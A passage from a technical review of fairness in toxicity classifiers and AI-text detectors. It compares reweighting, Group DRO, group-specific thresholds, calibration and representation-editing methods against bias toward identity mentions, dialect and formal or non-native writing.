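Both methods raised BPSN AUC for every identity, so fewer harmless comments about these groups scored higher than toxic comments about other things. But BNSP AUC fell for all four identities with enough toxic comments to measure it. For comments about white people, reweighting lowered it from 0.948 to 0.830, so more abuse of white people scored below harmless comments. Subgroup AUC did not change.

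### A level shift or an overlap?

The AUCs for comments about white people are enough for a rough reconstruction of the scores. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of comment. If the averages of two kinds differ by D, the AUC between them is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.780 then means a difference of 1.09. The three AUCs give these averages, with harmless comments that mention no identity set to zero:

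| Kind of comment | Ordinary training | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no identity | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, about white people | 1.29 | 0.34 |
| Toxic, about white people | 2.30 | 1.35 |
| Toxic, no identity | 2.38 | 2.03 |

Under ordinary training, mentioning white people raises the scores of harmless comments a lot but hardly changes those of toxic ones. The two sets of scores therefore overlap, in a pattern that closely resembles the earlier Gaussian example with averages of 0, 1 and 2. The reconstruction implies an AUC of 0.95 for comments that mention no identity, which fits the reported overall AUC of 0.940. The subgroup AUC for comments about Black people is similar to the low one for comments about white people. For comments about Christians, women and men, it is above 0.9, so overlap is a smaller problem for them.

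Reweighting moves both kinds of comments about white people down by 0.95, which is what a change of threshold for that group would do. It also brings the toxic and harmless comments without an identity closer together. The reconstructed scores allow a comparison with separate thresholds, with recall on toxic comments that mention no identity fixed at 90%:

| Rule | False positives, no identity | False positives, white people | Recall, white people |
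|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one threshold | 14% | 58% | 89% |
| Reweighting, one threshold | 23% | 34% | 73% |
| Ordinary training, higher threshold for the group | 14% | 34% | 73% |
| Ordinary training, equal false-positive rates | 14% | 14% | 47% |

Raising the threshold for comments about white people gives them the same error rates as reweighting, without adding false alarms on other comments. Reweighting leaves a smaller gap in false alarm rates between the two groups, 11 points compared with 20 for the raised threshold, but only because it adds false alarms on the other comments. Closing the gap completely with separate thresholds would let through more than half of the abuse aimed at white people. Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two fairness methods. On these figures, the ordinary model with separate thresholds is the better choice for an operator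 who can detect mentions of white people and is allowed to treat those comments differently.

The comparison depends on the assumed shape of the score distribution and on only 276 comments. With so few comments, the 95% margin of error for a subgroup AUC is roughly ±0.06. Comparing models on the same comments narrows the margin somewhat, but the comparison could still have missed a modest improvement in ranking within the group.

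### What the weights should have done

The weights give another check on whether reweighting only shifted the scores. Surana's percentages imply that about 183 of the 276 comments about white people are harmless, so about 34% are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. By the weight-to-logit formula, balancing the labels within each group should raise the log-odds of comments about white people by about 0.7 and those of comments without an identity by about 2.4. Comments about white people should therefore drop by about 1.8 relative to the rest. The changes in BPSN and BNSP AUC go in that direction.

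The probabilities do not fit a simple shift, though. Such a shift should have raised the average probability for harmless comments about white people, but that average fell from 0.214 to 0.129. For comments that mention no identity, a rise of 2.4 would have turned a probability of 2% into 19% and made them badly calibrated, but their calibration error rose only from 0.010 to 0.025.

Reweighting also spread the scores out. The share of harmless comments about white people with a probability above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, or from one comment to about 19, although the average fell. The comment comparing police shootings of white and black people scored 0.68 after ordinary training and 0.99 after reweighting. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores cannot lower most of them while raising others. The scores may have spread because weights of up to 50 led the network to memorize a few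 rare comments, in which case the formula no longer applies.

Group DRO also changed individual scores, raising the comment about police shootings to 0.98 and lowering a comment about "an old white guy" from 0.65 to 0.14. Comments moved within the group's ranking, but subgroup AUC didn't change because new mistakes roughly cancelled the improvements. There is therefore no sign that either method produced a better feature for judging comments about white people.

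### Why thresholds and temperature scaling seemed to fail

Surana also gave each identity its own threshold on the ordinary model, chosen to bring the group's total error rate as close as possible to that of comments that mention no identity. On the test set, the error gap for comments about white people fell only from 0.199 to 0.197. For comments about Muslims, it grew from 0.093 to 0.112, a difference of about five comments. Surana concludes that thresholds cannot fix the bias because a small share of harmless comments have extreme scores.

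The test doesn't rule out using thresholds to equalize false-positive rates, because total error also depends on how many comments are toxic. Suppose a classifier has 60% recall and a 2% false-positive rate in both groups, and so satisfies equalized odds. If 8% of one group's comments and 34% of the other's are toxic, it misclassifies 5.0% of all comments in the first group and 14.9% in the second, a gap of about 10 points.

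Total error is even harder to reduce because the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments overlap. With the reconstructed scores, no threshold brings the error rate on comments about white people below about 27%, which is roughly the ordinary model's error rate at a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold would reduce false positives but add about as many false negatives. Evaluating thresholds as a remedy for false positives would require choosing them by false-positive rate and reporting the loss in recall.

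Temperature scaling could not change the decisions, because it cannot move a probability across 0.5. The best temperature was 1.0 for all three models, so their calibration did not change either. Group DRO had the worst calibration, with an overall error of 0.134, and had raised the scores of most harmless comments. Platt scaling, which can also shift all scores up or down, might have partly corrected this, but Surana did not try it.

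Reweighting improved the ranking across groups but worsened calibration. Calibration error was higher for comments about white people than for comments that mention no identity, by 0.077 under ordinary training and by 0.232 under reweighting. Some loss of calibration is expected, because the weights train the model for an artificial population in which half of each group's comments are toxic. A separate calibration curve for each group could correct the probabilities. But if reweighting had only shifted the scores, these curves would also undo the shift and return the BPSN AUC to its value under ordinary training.

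Another option is to leave uncertain comments to human moderators. When the ordinary model passed on the 30% of comments with the least confident scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But for comments about white people, the error rate never fell below 14%, whichever model Surana used and however many comments it passed on. Many of the misclassified comments had confident scores, so the model did not pass them on.

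### Other tests on online comments

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, got better results from postprocessing. They fine-tuned more than a dozen language models on Civil Comments and on HateXplain, a smaller collection of social media posts. They measured the gap between groups as the larger of the differences in recall and false-positive rate. For BERT on Civil Comments, a method that transforms the scores and then applies a threshold reduced this gap from 0.18 to 0.08 for comments that mention religion, and from 0.10 to 0.05 for those that mention gender. For race it fell only from 0.10 to 0.09, and for LGBT people it stayed at 0.15.

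The small gain for race is consistent with the overlap in Surana's data, although Baldini and colleagues did not report subgroup AUC. They fitted the correction to broad categories such as "any religion", so the LGBT result may partly reflect a correction designed for gender as a whole. Changing the single threshold used for all comments sometimes helped on Civil Comments, though usually less than transforming the scores, and did not help on HateXplain. Hardt and colleagues' method greatly reduced the gap on HateXplain, but in some cases it lowered balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless posts that pass) by more than six percentage points.

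Retraining the same model with a different random seed could change the gap by up to 0.05 on Civil Comments and by 0.15 or more on HateXplain, while accuracy hardly changed. Comparing one training run with a new loss to one without it is therefore weak evidence that the loss reduced bias. Postprocessing is easier to judge because the results before and after it come from the same trained model.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models that face changed conditions, reports that balancing toxic and harmless comments, without using identities, gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.2% on Civil Comments. That is almost as high as Group DRO and the refitted last layer reached in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. The set-ups differ, but the similar figures support the suspicion that much of the gain from those methods amounts to a lower threshold. *WILDS* also suggests that raters may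 disagree more about comments on some identities, which would make those groups' labels noisier. Noisy labels would lower subgroup AUC even for a classifier that judged every comment correctly. One of Surana's false alarms is a comment about "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville", which another rater might well have called toxic.

The results also depend on how the data is divided into groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested Group DRO and resampling with different groupings of the same datasets, including Civil Comments. Some groupings improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, while others reduced it.

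### Dialect

False alarms on African American English are harder to correct, because the bias is partly in the labels. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all the classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English. The review also cites evidence that raters with more racist beliefs are more likely to label text in the dialect as toxic.

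The bias persists in toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier that developers can download today. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that it gave text in African American English an average score 1.8 times as high as text in Standard American English. This ratio doesn't show whether a separate threshold would help, because it can't distinguish a uniform shift in scores from overlap between the scores of toxic and non-toxic text.

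In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) compared changing the training data with removing dialect information from the representation. They used about 100,000 tweets labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful, and used another classifier to infer each tweet's dialect. One training set kept the original mix of labels in each dialect, and the other gave both dialects the same mix. On each set, they trained RoBERTa normally and with two adversarial methods. The table gives the percentage of tweets wrongly classified as abusive.

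| Label mix in training | Method | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Original | Alternating adversary | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| Original | Reversed gradients | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Same in both dialects | Ordinary | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| Same in both dialects | Alternating adversary | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| Same in both dialects | Reversed gradients | 8.6 | 5.9 |

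With the original mix of labels, the adversarial methods cut the accuracy of most dialect predictors from 83% to below 35%, but the gap in false alarms between dialects stayed about the same. Hiding the dialect was not enough to narrow the gap, and Shen and colleagues found the same with sentiment. Balancing the labels without an adversary widened the gap. Only balancing the labels and using an adversary together narrowed it, from 5.8 points to 3.9 or 2.7.

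Some of that improvement came from giving the false alarms a different label. With balanced labels, the share of tweets in African American English wrongly called hateful rose from 1.5% to 4.4% with the alternating adversary and to 3.4% with reversed gradients. When Iftimie and Zinn merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one category, which is closer to a moderator's decision, the adversarial methods did not clearly help with either training set. Iftimie and Zinn also measured all errors against the original labels, which may be biased against the dialect.

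### Commercial services and chat models

Many websites buy moderation as a service and can adjust only the threshold. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five such services in 2024. A new threshold could correct some of the failures they found. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that are often hateful without using slurs, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the others. Its AUC was 0.829, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones.

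Google's separate text moderation service had a worse problem, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews although half were harmless. Its pinned AUC for this group was 0.49, about the level of chance. Pinned AUC is computed on a sample drawn half from the group's texts and half from the whole dataset. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) warns that it is unreliable when toxicity rates differ between identities, but Hartmann and colleagues had balanced the labels in each group. A different threshold would help little with a ranking that poor. The companies may have changed both services since the audit.

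A single threshold or calibration curve for everyone can still serve other purposes, such as measuring how common abuse is. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Hale and colleagues (2020) found that raw scores from Perspective and another classifier matched human judgements poorly on tweets aimed at candidates in Britain's 2017 election. They used newly labelled tweets to recalibrate the scores for this purpose.

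Chat models and newer moderation models still flag harmless texts and miss harmful ones. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general-purpose language models wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless texts on average. Four models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms and had better calibrated probabilities, but they could miss more harmful texts. This difference might be due to a stricter threshold as much as better judgement. Some moderation models also still respond to individual words. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that three of them agreed with a simple blocklist more often than chance would predict, with agreement scores of 0.25 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such blocklists also catch harmless uses of identity terms.

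An operator who can't retrain the model can correct its scores by prompting. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) replace the group named in a sentence with other groups and compare the toxicity scores. If the scores vary too much, they prompt the model again to judge the meaning of the sentence and keep its probabilities within 0.02 of each other. In their example, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.72 for Black people and from 0.82 to 0.73 for immigrants, and rises from 0.69 to 0.71 for white people.

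This addresses the effect of the identity word directly, but the main measures are based on the variation between scores, so good results on them are only weak evidence of few false alarms. A model that gives every sentence a score of 0.7 would do perfectly on them. The rule for starting the correction also looks too strict. It requires a combined risk of 0.35, and the variation in the example contributes only about 0.013. The model's average inconsistency across many sentences would need to be implausibly large to make up the rest.

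Fine-tuning and prompting also have different strengths against dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) measured how language models attribute traits such as intelligence or rudeness to writers of different dialects. Fine-tuning reduced the overall bias when the model judged one text at a time. When the model compared two texts directly, fine-tuning reduced the bias for some traits, such as rudeness and aggression, but increased it for others, such as intelligence and politeness. Prompting reduced bias in direct comparisons and sometimes did better than fine-tuning, but its results depended more on the prompt's wording. A moderator who scores posts one by one would therefore have more reason to try fine-tuning, though the study did not test toxicity decisions.

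## Detectors of AI-written text, where the biased signal is also the useful one

An identity word is a poor clue to abuse, so a better toxicity classifier can learn to ignore it. A detector of AI-written text may not be able to ignore predictability in the same way. Language models tend to write predictable prose, and so do careful human writers. Smirnov argues that detectors also need predictability to recognise text from language models that were not in their training data, so removing the bias would remove that ability. The experiments show this conflict in small detectors tested on text from unfamiliar generators. They do not establish that every method must fail, and some commercial detectors now flag very little human writing.

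### Language learners and formal writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-written. They unanimously flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the rest. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure of each word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

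When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged only 11.8% of them, although a machine had now written part of the text. Simplifying the American essays raised the share flagged to 56.7%. The samples were small, most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the two groups of writers also differed in age and task.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL essays were still more predictable, with a perplexity of about 12 compared with 20, but Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so something else must have caused the gap. In Czech, learners' essays were less predictable than those of native schoolchildren, probably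 because grammatical errors are hard to predict, and none of three detectors was consistently biased against learners. In English, however, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that Stowe and colleagues found sixteen detection systems more likely to label learners' essays as machine-written. It suggests that part of such gaps may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes.

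Smirnov found the largest gap in a different group. At a threshold that caught 90% of familiar AI text, one detector flagged 8.0% of formal essays by native-speaking students and 7.1% of scientific papers, but about 0.1% of exam essays by English learners. Correcting a learner's grammar raised the detector's estimated probability of AI authorship by 0.15 to 0.21. Grammatical errors may therefore make learners' writing less likely to be flagged, while a limited vocabulary makes it more likely.

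### Error rates of current detectors

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open one based on RoBERTa on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of them, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero flagged 0.7% and the open detector flagged 95%. Recalibration could not fix the open detector, because its AUC on résumés was between 0.40 and 0.53, about as good as guessing.

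The research group Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of the same commercial detectors. The human texts were 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three recent models wrote the AI texts, either from a short prompt or in imitation of five passages by a particular author.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI text missed, short prompt | AI text missed, imitation | Imitation, scientific writing only |
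|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Zero errors in 495 passages would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.6% even if the passages were independent, and they are not fully independent because each author supplied five. Neither study compared learners with native speakers or tested student essays, so neither rules out the gaps that Liang and colleagues and Smirnov found. But both studies show that a detector can catch most AI text without flagging a large share of formal human writing, at least for the kinds of text they tested.

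### Thresholds for genres, lengths and styles

Setting a separate threshold for each genre greatly reduces some of the errors. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Originality.ai missed 37% of text by Claude Opus 4 at a threshold of 0.5. With genre-specific thresholds, ranging from 0.003 for novels to 0.72 for résumés, it missed less than 5% in every genre and flagged at most about 2% of the human text. AI-written novels scored low, but human novels scored even lower. This is a level shift between genres, and an operator can usually tell which genre a text belongs to. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested them on, so error rates on new text would probably be somewhat higher.

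Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, automate this kind of correction with an algorithm called FairOPT. They divided texts into 15 groups by combining three lengths with five personality traits, which another language model inferred from the writing style. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every group the same starting threshold, such as 0.5.
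2. Compute each group's loss, which is its negative accuracy plus a penalty if its F1 score falls below a minimum. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.)
3. Raise and lower the threshold slightly to see which way the loss falls, and take a step in that direction.
4. Stop when every group reaches the minimum accuracy and F1 score and the gaps between groups are below a preset limit.

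The fairness requirement appears only in the stopping rule. Each step makes a group's threshold more accurate without regard to the other groups, so the gap shrinks only if this happens to help the groups with the most errors.

They fitted the thresholds to one detector's scores on 19,117 texts, then applied them to nine detectors on 4,779 new texts. They measured the balanced error rate, which is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of AI texts missed. The gap in this rate between the best and worst groups fell from 55.1 to 43.4 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 63.8% to 63.4%. The paper's abstract gives the loss in accuracy as 0.003%, but it is about 0.3 percentage points.

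These results are weak evidence about how well separate thresholds can work for a good detector. A gap of 55 points means the worst group's error rate was at least 55% on average, which is worse than random guessing. For one detector on one dataset, accuracy rose by 23 points, so 0.5 must have been a poor threshold for its scores. The balanced error rate includes both misses and false positives, so its gap can shrink without the false-positive gap shrinking. None of the 15 groups corresponds to language learners or formal writers.

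### The direction that carries over to new generators

Smirnov's experiments start from a language model not trained to detect AI text. One direction in its representation is the average vector of AI-written texts minus the average vector of human answers to questions. Another, the typicality axis, tracks how predictable human texts are to a reference model. The cosine between the two directions is 0.79 (an angle of about 38°). The model's representation therefore already partly separates human from AI-written text.

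The next step is to fine-tune the model as a detector and split its score into two parts. The inherited part follows the direction that existed before fine-tuning, and the residual is at right angles to it. On text from new generators, the inherited part has an AUC of 0.72 to 0.86, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the residual and 0.84 for the full detector. The high scores for formal human essays also come from the inherited part.

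Other tests support the claim that position along this axis matters. When Smirnov compared only AI and human texts with similar positions on it, AUC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Matching the texts by their perplexity under a separate language model lowered AUC only to 0.83, so the axis is not the same as ordinary perplexity. Making a language model choose less likely words also caused 86 of 100 previously detected texts to pass as human. However, on newspaper articles, which were in the training data, AUC stayed at 0.99 even after matching on the axis.

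A linear classifier on the original model's vectors reached an AUC of 0.752 on new generators, compared with 0.831 for the fine-tuned detector. It therefore achieved 76% of the fine-tuned detector's improvement over chance (an AUC of 0.5). The same kind of classifier reached 0.893 with about 25 labelled examples per class, but those examples appear to come from the new generators, an advantage the fine-tuned detector did not have.

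Detectors of Chinese text and Python code also favoured less typical human writing. But the test with matched positions did not give the same result for Chinese and Python as for English, because other clues still separated human work from the new generator's. The evidence that detecting new generators depends on this one axis is therefore limited to English.

### One detector at three thresholds

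The study's main detector uses ELECTRA, a language model about the size of BERT. At a threshold chosen for 1% false alarms on reference human text, it flags 40% of formal student essays. It flags only 5.5% at a threshold that catches 90% of AI text from its own domain, because it separates that text so well that the threshold can be very strict. At a threshold that catches 90% of text from unseen generators, it flags 69%. Detectors using two other language models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, flag 45% and 76% under the same condition.

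Smirnov models the scores of AI text and formal essays as two normal distributions with the same spread. Under this model, their averages are 2.87 standard deviations apart based on the rate for familiar generators, but only 0.79 apart based on the 69% figure. AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.71.

These distances imply that a separate threshold for formal writers, set to flag 5% of their essays, would still catch about 89% of AI text from generators seen in training, but only about 20% from unseen ones. Recalibration therefore works well for seen generators but not for new ones, because the scores of their text overlap too much with those of formal writers' essays.

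The 69% figure is a severe case because the formal essays also come from a different collection than the AI texts. When the human and AI texts come from the same domain, the figure is 13%. A school that compares human essays on its own assignments with AI essays on the same assignments would be closer to the 13% case.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Smirnov tried six families of intervention. Unless otherwise noted, the table shows false positives on formal student essays at 90% recall on familiar text. It reports detection of new generators as AUC.

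| Intervention | False positives | Detection of new generators |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the axis after training | 5.5% → 4.7% | almost unchanged |
| LEACE | up by 10.7 points | unchanged |
| Training for the same behaviour across generators (ELECTRA) | 4.6% → 4.0% | stays high |
| Penalty on the pooled correlation with surprise (RoBERTa) | 40% → 98% | 0.89 → 0.04 |
| Adversarial training | 21% → 32% (newspaper articles, default threshold) | 0.76 → 0.16 |
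| Removing the axis during training | 0.2% → 2.5% (newspaper articles) | stays high |

LEACE reduced the gap between the groups' averages along the axis from 5.0 to nearly zero, but false positives rose. LEACE equalizes only averages, but the false-positive rate at a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring essays. Erasure can also lower the scores of AI texts, so the operator has to lower the threshold to keep recall at 90%.

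The figures for adversarial training do not show whether it made the bias worse, because the rise from 21% to 32% at the default threshold could have happened just because all scores went up. Smirnov did not measure this method, or axis removal during training, on student essays at matched recall.

A loss of information alone would bring AUC down only to 0.5, so the lowest AUCs also reflect something else. At 0.04, the detector ranks human texts above AI texts from new generators almost every time, and reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.96. The correlation penalty had made surprising texts score higher within each group, and the new generators' text was probably too predictable to score highly. An operator could not safely reverse the score, because it still ranks familiar texts correctly. But the result suggests that the penalty overcorrected, and it doesn't prove that a detector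 must lose its ability to generalize when it stops using predictability.

Training for the same behaviour across generators gave mixed results on other language models. With RoBERTa, detection of text from new generators fell from 87% to 10% at a 5% false-positive rate. With DeBERTa, the false-positive rate fell from 69% to 63% on student essays but rose from 34% to 77% on newspaper articles. Combining eight detectors did not help either, as the best combination flagged 18% of formal writing at matched recall, compared with 8% for the best single detector.

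### Removing the axis from a finished detector

The axis-removal operator edits a text's representation without retraining the detector. If d is the typicality axis, u(x) a text's position along it and ε the strength of the correction, the edit and its effect on a linear head's score are

h(x) → h(x) − ε·u(x)·d, and change in score = −ε·u(x)·(w·d).

If w·d is 0.5, for example, a text at position 4 loses 2 points at full strength and a text at position 1 loses 0.5. For a head with extra layers, the formula is approximate but works well for ε up to about 0.7.

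The best result came from a detector that, before the edit, caught no AI texts when its threshold allowed 1% false alarms on newspaper articles. Many articles scored as high as AI texts, so a threshold high enough to clear 99% of articles also cleared every AI text. After the edit, the detector caught 90.4% of AI texts at the same false-alarm rate.

The edit improved this detector's ranking of AI text against newspaper articles, raising the AUC from 0.955 to 0.991, which no new threshold could have achieved. But recall on text from 2025 commercial models fell from 81.8% to 74.1% at a 1% false-alarm rate, and student essays had more false positives. Smirnov describes the operator as moving false positives around without erasing the bias, because AUC on new generators did not improve. That description understates the improvement on newspaper articles.

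The same operator reduced the false positive rate on a dialect task from 44.4% to 24.4%. AUC rose only from 0.920 to 0.925, so a shift in the scores may account for much of the drop.

### A larger model and more labelled writing

Recalibration did better with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. This detector flagged 61% of newspaper articles at its default threshold, but 16% at a threshold that caught 90% of AI text and 5% at one that caught 80%. Under the normal model, the default threshold caught about 99% of AI text, so moving to the 90% threshold lowered recall by roughly 9 points and the false positive rate by 45. The lower rate was available from the start, since recalibration did not change the ranking. Axis removal had almost no effect on this detector because its scoring direction is nearly at right angles to the typicality axis.

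This helps operators who can choose their own threshold, but a 16% false-positive rate is still far too high to justify accusing journalists of using AI. The result also concerns journalism, which smaller detectors could already separate fairly well from AI text at matched recall.

Labelled human writing from the affected group helped in the harder case, where the threshold was set to catch 90% of text from unseen generators. Labelled student essays reduced the false positive rate on student essays from 68% to 42%. Using labelled essays by English learners instead raised the students' rate to 72%. With labels for both groups, the rates were 50% for students and 17% for learners. A strong fairness penalty lowered the students' rate to 14%, but the learners' rate then reached 80%.

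The developer therefore has to cover every group that will use the detector, since improving it for one group can make it worse for another. This is easier for a company with a large collection of human writing. According to Epoch AI, Pangram's developers report that they repeatedly search for human texts that the detector wrongly flags and train on them. Some of the conflict remains, since Pangram flagged none of the 165 human scientific passages but missed a quarter of the AI imitations in that genre. But this is much milder than having to choose between missing most new AI text and flagging 69% of formal essays.

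### Is there only one direction?

Smirnov's proofs assume that a detector's score for a human text depends only on the text's position along the typicality axis. As evidence, the paper reports that a single direction reproduces at least 99% of the full detector's AUC on familiar text. But a linear head always scores text along a single direction, that of w. The assumption also requires that direction to be the typicality axis, or at least to rank human texts the same way it does.

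The paper reports two very different cosines between the typicality axis and ELECTRA's decision direction. One appendix gives 0.79, but the main text gives that figure for the cosine between the typicality axis and the difference between average vectors, which is a different quantity. Another appendix gives 0.103, an angle of 84°, using a linear approximation of the fine-tuned detector's decision that reproduces the detector's scores almost perfectly.

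Axis position and score can be strongly correlated even when the cosine is small, because texts may vary much more along one direction than along others. Smirnov reports a correlation of 0.94 in absolute value between the two. If axis position is uncorrelated with the rest of what determines the score, a cosine of 0.79 requires texts to vary about twice as much along the axis as along the rest, and a cosine of 0.103 requires about 27 times as much. With equal variation, a cosine of 0.103 would give a correlation of only 0.10. Large differences in spread do occur in language models' representations, but whether the one-dimensional assumption holds then depends on the mix of texts as well as on the detector.

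Smirnov removed the decision direction from the typicality axis, and what remained still predicted each group's false-positive rate just as well. A linear score depends only on the component of a text's representation along its own direction, so what remained cannot affect it. Typicality must instead be correlated with something that does. Smirnov presents this check as proof that the forecasts of false positives are not circular, and they do seem useful. But the paper also states that typicality "is the decision statistic", which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

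Removing the typicality axis may not reduce the bias if the detector's decision depends mostly on other directions. On student essays, the operator barely reduced the bias, and LEACE increased it. These results may mean that Smirnov removed the wrong direction rather than that the bias and the useful signal are inseparable.

Evidence from other detectors also counts against one shared direction. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers and on versions of them that professional editors had corrected. Among documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised LastDE+'s false-positive rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Heavier editing tended to produce larger shifts, both up and down. If all detectors judged texts by the same kind of polish, the same edits should have moved their scores the same way.

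Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, looked for features that explain how well detectors handle new conditions. They trained detectors on text from seven language models, four domains and six kinds of prompt, and measured 80 linguistic features. Some features, such as passive voice, correlated strongly with performance in particular tests, but none did in all of them. This makes a single explanation less likely, but it does not rule out a common direction inside the detectors, because the study measured visible features of the text.

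### What is proved and what was only tried

The proofs cover group-blind recalibration, rules that use only the typicality axis, and penalties on the pooled correlation. The result about penalties holds without the one-dimensional assumption, as does the basic result that an increasing transformation leaves false-positive rates at matched recall unchanged. The other results apply to a real detector only if its decisions depend only on that axis. Smirnov acknowledges in an appendix that there is no theorem that every training method that removes the dependence on typicality also removes the ability to detect new generators. A proof would need a circular premise, and the operator is a counterexample because it removes the dependence from a finished detector while preserving that ability.

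The broader claim therefore rests on the methods that Smirnov tried and on a survey of 56 deployed detectors. In the survey, fairness to formal writers and detection of new generators had a rank correlation of −0.85. But the analysis leaves out 20 detectors that did badly on both, and removing such cases strengthens a negative correlation and can create one where none existed. The survey also found no detector that did well on both, which is more informative than the correlation, although the closest one had a fairness score of 0.4955 and needed only 0.5.

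One promising alternative changes what the detector measures. A text can be predictable because a machine wrote it or because it belongs to a predictable genre, such as a formal essay. The best test compares its probability under AI writing with its probability under human writing:

Λ(x) = p(x | AI) / p(x | human).

A detector that relies on perplexity uses it as a substitute for the text's probability under AI writing, and doesn't compare that with its probability under human writing. Formal essays are probable under both, so the ratio of the two can be low even when perplexity is also low. Smirnov added the comparison using a second language model trained on human text. The AUC between AI text and formal student essays rose from 0.805 to 0.907, and between AI text and newspaper articles from 0.838 to 0.992. These figures use the best weight for the second model, so they may be optimistic.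 Existing detectors that make a similar comparison are fairer to formal writers but can miss more AI text. At the same false-alarm rate, one such detector, Binoculars, caught 15.9% of text from held-out generators, while a classifier on a language model's representation caught 96.6%.

Better training data may also weaken the link between formality and AI. *MELD* (2026) trains a detector on 1.25 million AI rewrites of scientific passages from before 2021, matched to the human originals in topic, field, length and mathematical content. Because both the human and AI texts are formal, formality is less useful for telling them apart. *MELD* also gives each family of generators its own classification task instead of treating all AI text as one class. *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) tries to remove information about style and topic because it assumes, contrary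 to Smirnov, that this information harms detection of new kinds of text.

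## When group-specific thresholds are possible and lawful

Group-specific thresholds can close many gaps that a common threshold can't, but the operator has to know which group each text belongs to, have enough labelled texts from that group, and be legally allowed to set thresholds by group. Genre thresholds helped one commercial detector of AI-written text because anyone can see whether a text is a novel or a résumé, but readers can rarely tell from an essay whether its author grew up speaking English. A website that moderates comments about an identity can often meet all three conditions. A US employer may not be able to, because federal law bans different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

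### When a second classifier guesses the group

Word lists can find most mentions of an identity, but the operator usually needs a second classifier to infer an author's dialect, race or first language. That classifier's mistakes leave part of the gap between groups uncorrected.

Suppose the group in the earlier level-shift example is writers of a dialect whose comments all score 1 point too high. Thresholds of 0.718 for other writers and 1.718 for dialect writers give both groups a false-positive rate of 24%. Suppose also that dialect writers post 10% of the harmless comments, and a program recognises 80% of their comments but mistakes 5% of other people's for dialect. The program's errors don't depend on the toxicity score.

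| Rule | False positives, others | False positives, dialect | Real gap | Gap by inferred group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.718 | 24% | 61% | 37 points | 23 points |
| 1.718 for known dialect writers | 24% | 24% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.718 for inferred dialect writers | 23% | 31% | 8 points | −8 points |
| 1.42 for inferred dialect writers | 23% | 39% | 16 points | 0 |
| 2.13 for inferred dialect writers | 23% | 23% | 0 | −16 points |

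When groups are inferred, the threshold of 1.718 leaves a real gap of 8 points, because a fifth of the dialect comments are still judged by the lower threshold. An auditor who uses the same inferred groups sees the opposite bias, because the comments marked as dialect include low-scoring comments by other people. If the operator lowers the threshold to 1.42 to remove this apparent bias, the audit shows no gap, but the real gap doubles.

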